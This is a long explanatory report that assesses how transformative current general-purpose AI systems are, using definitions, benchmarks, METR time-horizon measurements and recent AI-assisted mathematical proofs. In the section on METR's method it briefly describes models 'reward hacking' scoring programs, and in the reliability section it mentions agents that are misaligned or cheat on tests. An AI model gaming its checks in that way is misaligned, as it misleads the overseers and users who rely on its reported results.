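# How transformative are current general-purpose AI systems?

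## What general-purpose AI systems are, and what "transformative" means

A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, together with the software around it, that can do many kinds of mental work without having been designed for any one of them. The same system can translate a letter, fix a computer program and work through a mathematical proof. Such systems became widely known in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people have disagreed ever since about how much and how soon they will change the world. Much of that disagreement depends on what "transformative" means. Some writers use the word for a new way of handling invoices and others for an event on the scale of the invention of farming, so a claim that is plainly true in one sense may be false, or at least premature, in the other.

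### Models, systems and agents

Each system is built around a model, which is a neural network: a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make the model in stages, which Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a review of the technology's economics. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights using huge quantities of text until the network predicts the next word well. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a purpose, for example by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. Inference is the everyday use of the finished model to respond to users' requests, during which the weights don't change.

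Older programs worked differently. MYCIN, an early medical system, only diagnosed infections, following rules its programmers had written. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network has no such logical structure fixed in advance. The range of things it can produce is therefore open-ended, and includes prose, code, images, chemical structures and proofs.

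The distinction between a model and a system matters because companies can sell one model as different systems. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, released two products which, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model often answers it instead. Mythos is for approved organisations whose legitimate work those safeguards would obstruct. So the answer to a question such as "can this model find flaws in software?" may differ between the two products.

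An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. The surrounding software gives the model the goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, and the software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the budget runs out. Claude Code, an example that Baily and colleagues give, reads and changes files directly and runs the tests, whereas a chatbot suggests code that the programmer has to paste in. Agents can also direct other agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model running loosely specified engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

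### Benchmarks and the leading systems of late 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One well-known composite is the Intelligence Index, published by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026). Its fifth version, of 27 October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One of the coding tests counts a change to a program as a success if the program's maintainers would accept it, and the science portion includes 70 research tasks that an agent carries out at a computer terminal. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, because a model that has met a public question during training may simply reproduce the answer. Even with this protection, the score measures only performance on the test, and Baily and colleagues note that researchers still debate how much it reveals about similar-looking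 office work.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index for a day with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 28 October, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported a score of 59 for Google's new model, which at first only selected cybersecurity teams could use. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2 came out. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 beats both Carbon and GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests that all three took, though Carbon scored higher on a test of business workflows, with 53.9% against 51.4%. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for its users' hardest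 projects. Because the margins are so small and new versions come out so often, a ranking can identify the leading companies but shows little else.

All three companies keep the weights of these models private and sell access. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weights models with 46 points, before Moonshot had released the weights. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured, and the new version of the index widened the gap between open and closed models from 3 points to 12. Open weights also bear on whether change lasts, because a company can switch off its own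 service but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

### The 2016 definition and how readers took it

"Transformative" is often used loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites several examples, including a 2018 report from the consultancy Deloitte on how AI was transforming finance and a White House statement from the same year that AI was quickly transforming American life. By that standard, AI was transformative years before ChatGPT, and this report's question would be largely settled.

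The stricter use comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose these two because he wanted to know how much a cause could matter at most, and so started from the developments that had mattered most in history.

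Since that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which any one of three conditions would satisfy:

- AI systems are capable of everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems are capable of doing, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
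- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Because the condition about jobs specifies a year, the standard stays the same as people move into new occupations. Karnofsky conceded that neither version of the definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one too.

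Readers still misunderstood the term. In a later note for the same organisation, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser suspects that this is partly because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

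According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's version of the note, by 1810 the industrial revolution may have been all but certain to transform the world, even though most of its effects still lay ahead. Developments in AI might likewise settle the outcome decades before anyone lives through it. This is reasonable, but it makes the definition hard to test, because no statistician in 1810 could have seen the coming transformation in the data.

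### Three levels of transformation

The White House's usage and Karnofsky's are far apart. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank CFG, uses a definition between the two, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2018. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that it is unclear what would count as radical, and try to improve on the definition by looking at what past transformations had in common.

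Their answer is practically irreversible change, meaning change that, once it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse. Their example is electricity. Trying to eliminate it now would disrupt health care and international trade and very likely kill large numbers of people. Transformations also differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large the change is relative to its time). They use these criteria to define three levels of transformation.

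Narrowly transformative AI has the potential to cause practically irreversible change mainly in a single domain or sector, such as warfare or education.

AI is transformative if it could cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society. One key indicator would be a widespread rise in economic productivity.

Radically transformative AI is transformative AI whose effects could be extreme enough to radically change the metrics of human progress and well-being, or to reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. Such changes would be on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

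Karnofsky's threshold therefore corresponds to the radical level. We call it the strict definition and use "transformative" alone for deep and practically irreversible change across society. Because the change must be practically irreversible, a technology can do a lot of harm without being transformative in this sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for instance, leave out racial and gender bias in AI software because societies have made progress against it and can continue to do so.

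### General-purpose technologies

Economists ask whether an invention is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or the computer. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the three usual characteristics: applicability across industries, continuous improvement, and strong complementarities with other innovations.

Baily and colleagues explain why they chose these marks by comparing a light bulb with a dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical power into electric current. Bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, and output per hour rose while firms were installing them. Once every workshop had them, productivity stayed at its higher level but grew no faster than before. The dynamo raised productivity for longer. Factories had carried power from a steam engine to each machine by belts, and replacing the belts with wires saved energy straight away. Wiring also allowed a less centralised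 layout, so firms redesigned their factories and gained again. Each secondary invention like this lifts growth temporarily, as the light bulb did, and a long series of them can sustain growth for decades, especially if the core technology keeps getting better and cheaper. Baily and colleagues add another class, inventions that improve the method of inventing. Their example is the microscope, which has a lasting effect on growth because it lowers the cost of research.

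*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD paper by Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), finds that generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology: pervasiveness, continuous improvement and "innovation spawning". The paper calls the evidence, some of which comes from patents, early. According to *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, PPC Land's trade-press account of the paper, later patents cited more than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 within three years, and the citing patents covered more fields of technology than the originals. That is decent evidence of spillovers, though from techniques older than ChatGPT.

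Sources differ in how firmly they state the conclusion. *AI and the Economy* states that AI satisfies all three conditions, while Baily and colleagues weakened their wording from "substantial evidence" in 2025 to "suggestive evidence" in 2026. Adoption is the hardest condition to judge because surveys give very different figures. Baily and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which roughly 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey, which included many large corporations, in which 88% did a few months earlier.

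Even if current AI systems clearly qualified as a general-purpose technology, that would not settle how large their effect will be. The list of past general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues adapt from earlier work ranges from the domestication of plants, which began the agricultural revolution, to lean production, a little-known method of running factories with minimal waste and spare stock.

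### Abilities and effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that would greatly outperform people in virtually every domain. Both terms describe a system's abilities, whereas "transformative" describes its effects on the world, according to the entry on transformative AI on the discussion site LessWrong.

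An AI system's effects on society may be larger or smaller than its range of abilities suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that AGI might change society radically, or might prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a less restrictive term than AGI. A system that analysed the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to transform the world while being useless at most other jobs.

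In practice, writers blur the line between what AI can do and what it has changed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines outperform people at every economically valuable task, then quotes Karnofsky's definition as though it were equivalent. The two differ, because a machine that could do everything except lay bricks would fail the first definition, however much it had already changed the world. The paper judges that the transformation has not happened yet, which is true under either definition. Karnofsky's definition also partly blurs this line, since its conditions about science and jobs both concern what AI systems are capable of. Whether AGI has arrived is a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at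 work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very strong in some places and weak in others. That description could be accurate even if the economic statistics showed no effect.

The timing of transformation is also ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products contain it; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, and economists forecast its economic effects, so two experts who expect the same future can name very different years. The gaps between these dates were often long for earlier technologies, but sufficiently capable AI might shorten them by helping with its own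 introduction.

"Current AI is transformative" can mean that these systems have already changed society deeply, or that they would if people adopted them fully. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all their levels by this potential because, they argue, nobody can know in advance what effects a given system will have. A claim about the next generation of systems is different from both, but it is easily confused with them because new generations arrive so quickly. For example, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote work, Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

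### Electricity, nuclear weapons and the smartphone

Electricity is the standard example of a transformative technology, because it is broad and impossible to give up, but it does not reach the radical level. Muehlhauser's chart puts the second industrial revolution, which included electricity, far below the first, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agree that electricity alone did not change the nature of civilisation as farming did. It is reasonable to ask whether any single invention could reach that level, and perhaps none has. Whether even steam power did is disputed, and the great transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is less like one technology than like a method for producing a cluster of them, in language, vision and robotics. That is a fair reply, but AI would still have to outdo electricity to meet the strict definition.

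Nuclear weapons are the model for the narrow level because they permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of economic life alone. Yet a large nuclear war would reverse progress on measures of human well-being within weeks, which would be a radical effect. So a technology whose effects have been narrow could still have radical ones, with no long period of adoption in between. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone see a similar difficulty in classifying autonomous weapons, which they call narrow while granting that an unprecedented war between great powers might follow from them.

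Smartphones are everywhere and have changed daily habits in most countries, and few owners would give them up. Yet Baily and colleagues note that productivity growth has stayed modest since smartphones and cloud computing matured. Their list of general-purpose technologies includes the computer and the internet but not the smartphone, which can be seen as an application of both. The smartphone therefore falls short of the transformative level on the productivity indicator, and anyone who thinks it is transformative has to argue from changes in social life that are much harder to measure. Generative AI could end up in the same position. Baily and colleagues write that it may prove no more important than the earlier advances in information technology that the long-run trend already includes.

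The following observations would satisfy each of the terms.

| Term | What one would have to observe | Past case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One field, such as warfare or policing, works differently because of AI, and nobody who wants the old arrangement back can restore it | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Productivity rises across most sectors, and switching the systems off would cripple essential services | Electricity |
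| Radically transformative (strict definition) | Long-run measures of income, health and the like bend as sharply as they did after the first industrial revolution | The industrial revolution as a whole |
| General-purpose technology | Most industries use it, it keeps improving, and firms build new products and working methods on it | The dynamo |
| AGI | A system matches people on any intellectual task in tests, whether or not anyone uses it | None agreed |
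| Superintelligence | A system far outperforms people in virtually every domain | None |

### If nobody ever trained a better model

To ask which level the present systems could reach without their successors, we can suppose that nobody ever trains a better model than those of December 2026. The weights stay the same, but everything else continues: firms adopt the systems, programmers improve the software around them, and chips get cheaper. Cheaper chips alone would make a difference, because more copies of the same model could run, and for longer on each problem. Baily and colleagues calculate from two typical graphics chips that the price of a given amount of computing fell by an average of 24% a year between 2007 and 2024.

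The narrow level looks within reach. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already thought it plausible with the much weaker AI of their day, if governments widely used automated surveillance or drone swarms. They add that for surveillance the outcome depends more on politics than on technology, which is still true with better models.

They leave open whether existing AI could also reach the transformative level. Without continuous improvement, it would lose one of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, and its contribution to growth would eventually fade, as the light bulb's did. It could still reach the transformative level, because the indicator is a pervasive rise in productivity, and a single large rise would be enough. The history of the dynamo offers some support for this, since part of the gain came from rearranging factories around electric power, which did not require a better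 dynamo. However, Baily and colleagues report several obstacles from case studies of four sectors: regulation, skill shortages, high adoption costs, and some disappointing projects. If a person has to check every output, a system may never get beyond the role of an assistant, however many firms buy it.

Reaching the radical level through jobs looks difficult with fixed models, because so much of the world's work in 2016 was manual. Fixed models could still reach it through science. Anthropic reports that, during testing before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. If models this capable kept producing results in many fields at once for decades, one of those results might start a transition of the required size, even if the models themselves never improved. But Karnofsky's condition requires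 systems that could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists unaided, and solving a few hard problems does not show that the models could run a whole research programme.

The supposition deliberately excludes one route to a new industrial revolution, in which present systems help to build better ones. People who expect very fast change will object that this route is the most important. A case that rests on it is a forecast about later systems and requires evidence about how quickly AI can improve AI, whereas the claim that present systems would be enough requires evidence about what they can already do and how far people will rely on them.

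## Capability: how long and how hard a task current systems can finish

Arguments about what current AI systems can do usually come back to one chart of successive models' time horizons, which METR, a non-profit research group, first published in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

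Human time is a useful unit because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues introduced a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, and the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic now reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools. The improvement is real, but the first scores were low partly because the exam's makers had filtered the questions against the best models of the time, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in Artificial Analysis's tests on HLE-Diamond, a later, refined version with 1,000 questions. An employer couldn't work out from any of these percentages what a model can do in a working day.

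### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues give examples of different lengths. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

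People then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

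Next, the model, running as an agent, makes six independent attempts at each task. METR looks for "reward hacks", in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the job, and reviewers correct the scores. The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. METR assumes that the probability of success, P, depends on the human time, t, as follows:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

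Here a reflects the model's overall ability, and b reflects how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by e^b. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P equals 50%, which occurs when a = b log₂ t.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and b is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so a − b log₂ t must equal ln 4, about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives about 2.31, the number of halvings needed to get from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Halving 27 hours 2.31 times divides it by about 5, which leaves 5.4 hours. For any success rate p, the horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/p − 1) to the power (ln 2)/b. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

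By the same rule, this model would have a 90% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of eight minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the estimate. Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve's two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately, so getting better at very long tasks may lower a model's 80% horizon.

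A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, many of which a model either always or never completes. On tasks near its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the headline rate suggests, and it is useful to know which kinds of task a model can do.

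A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

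In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 170 tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months over the six years, and 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were about a fifth as long. If the trend continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031.

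Progress since then has been faster. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, treated the 12-hour estimate as rough because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly every task in the suite, leaving too few failures to estimate its limit precisely. By May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

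METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) used these tasks and reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours was close, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

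If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month in the second half of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation. The data do little to guarantee this, and the rapid growth so far is much better established than any extrapolated date. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's earlier results. All four fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

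### How far to trust the human times

The human times for long tasks are the weakest numbers in the method. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the suite, 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26, largely because timing people is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing just two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars. These times matter because only long tasks can still separate the best models from one another.

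A reanalysis from late November suggests that errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

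The stability of the doubling time is unsurprising, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the slope. For instance, if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the better programmers, METR's times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

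Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different benchmark, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of models on a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, recommends reading horizons as summaries of one benchmark and not as constants of the model. That seems right for the level of a horizon, since an estimate like "27 hours" could easily be off by a factor of two or three. But horizons have clearly been growing several-fold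 each year, however people have measured them.

### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are not much like real jobs. The instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a program can score the result. The people METR times are also new to the material, so METR advises comparing them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. By that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

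Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. These results come from METR's suite, where even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and the drop in performance may be larger on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's.

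### Whether every doubling is the same amount of progress

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by a fixed amount whenever the time a human needs for it doubles. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

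The new method changes the estimates most for models from the era of GPT-4, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. For the strongest models in the study, the old and new methods give almost the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows how difficulty behaves beyond about 30 hours, the length of their longest tasks. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise quickly with little real improvement, and a steep one would make them stall while models were still getting better.

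Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, goes further and denies that AI capability has a proper scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but abilities usually have no such unit. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Time horizons have the same problem. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to about 12, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into something like an IQ score, shows steady progress over the same period. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with the vertical axis transformed, and sees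 nothing in the data to show which axis is right.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a partial answer. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost exactly, so within the tested range, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a roughly equal increase in estimated ability. But the calculation assumes a particular curve relating ability to success. Lewis objects that this kind of assumption determines the size of the steps in the Epoch index, and the same objection applies here.

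A simpler answer is that most practical questions don't require a scale of capability. A firm that wants to hand over a two-day programming job needs to know whether a model can do jobs like that. A time horizon helps somewhat with this, whatever "capability" turns out to be. Lewis's argument does count against statements such as "AI became ten times as capable this year". METR's figures show only that models can complete tasks about ten times as long.

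### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

METR's chart can't include the most impressive results of the past few months, because nobody could time a person doing them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

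On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite, which is called "blow-up". Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. How much of the idea came from the agents is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that blow-up can occur with no outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes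 singularity* (2026).

A less famous release may be more informative about how capable the systems are in general. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, with hardly any human guidance. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

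These results show that AI systems can now solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. They are hard to reconcile with the view that the systems only recombine what people have already worked out. But they show the best a system can do with many attempts or a gifted mathematician guiding it, whereas a time horizon describes how it does on an ordinary attempt. Making progress on one assignment in eleven would not be good enough in most jobs. In mathematics this rate is still extremely valuable, because a computer can easily separate the correct proofs from the failures, and a problem needs only one correct proof.

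### From checkable tasks to other work

Verifiable tasks, those whose results a computer can check quickly, are found mainly in mathematics and programming. Quick checking matters for training models as well as for sorting good attempts from bad. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust its weights to favour whatever led to success. This training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Choosing a new direction for research is one such open-ended task, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

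Some evidence suggests that the recent speed-up follows this division. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models were weaker on these. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, they designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but together they suggest that models are improving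 at this kind of task and are only just becoming adequate.

Work that looks verifiable may also have open-ended requirements. For example, a program can pass every automatic test and still be one that no colleague would want to maintain. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of the agents' work than when automatic tests did.

There are reasons to expect some of the progress to carry over. A long proof requires many judgements about which approach to try and when to abandon it, and Lean checks only the finished argument. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had to make most of these judgements without help. METR has also found exponential growth in horizons in other fields, though from very different starting points. And people can make some kinds of work easier to verify. Without Lean, experts would have had to check all 17 million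 lines of the Riemann proof by hand, and could hardly have finished.

These arguments are weaker for work that can't be retried. A company can't rerun a bad merger the way a mathematician can drop a bad approach and try another after losing some computing time. It is also unclear whether time horizons mean much outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own finding that how long a video-understanding task takes humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model is as likely to fail a ten-minute task in some field as a ten-hour one, no single task length can describe what it can do there.

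Models are probably getting better at open-ended work too, but from a lower level and at a speed that nobody has measured well. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. These tasks are hard both to train for and to score because there is no quick way to check the answers, so experts have to read the model's writing for each new result.

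## Reliability: how often the work can be trusted

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is able to do, including when conditions change. Capability is the best a system can achieve, so one success may be enough to prove it. OpenAI's unreleased model did no harm when it failed on thousands of mathematical problems, but a travel agency that lets an AI agent book flights has to answer for every booking.

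Unreliability also differs from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. An agent that misreads a date and books the wrong flight is unreliable. If it always picks the same airline because its training happened to reward that choice, it is misaligned, though it may be consistent. The customer gets a bad booking in both cases. Some failures, such as cheating on a test, are hard to classify as one or the other.

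### Four parts of reliability

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, in which a formatting mistake and a deleted database count as equal failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into four parts, following practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

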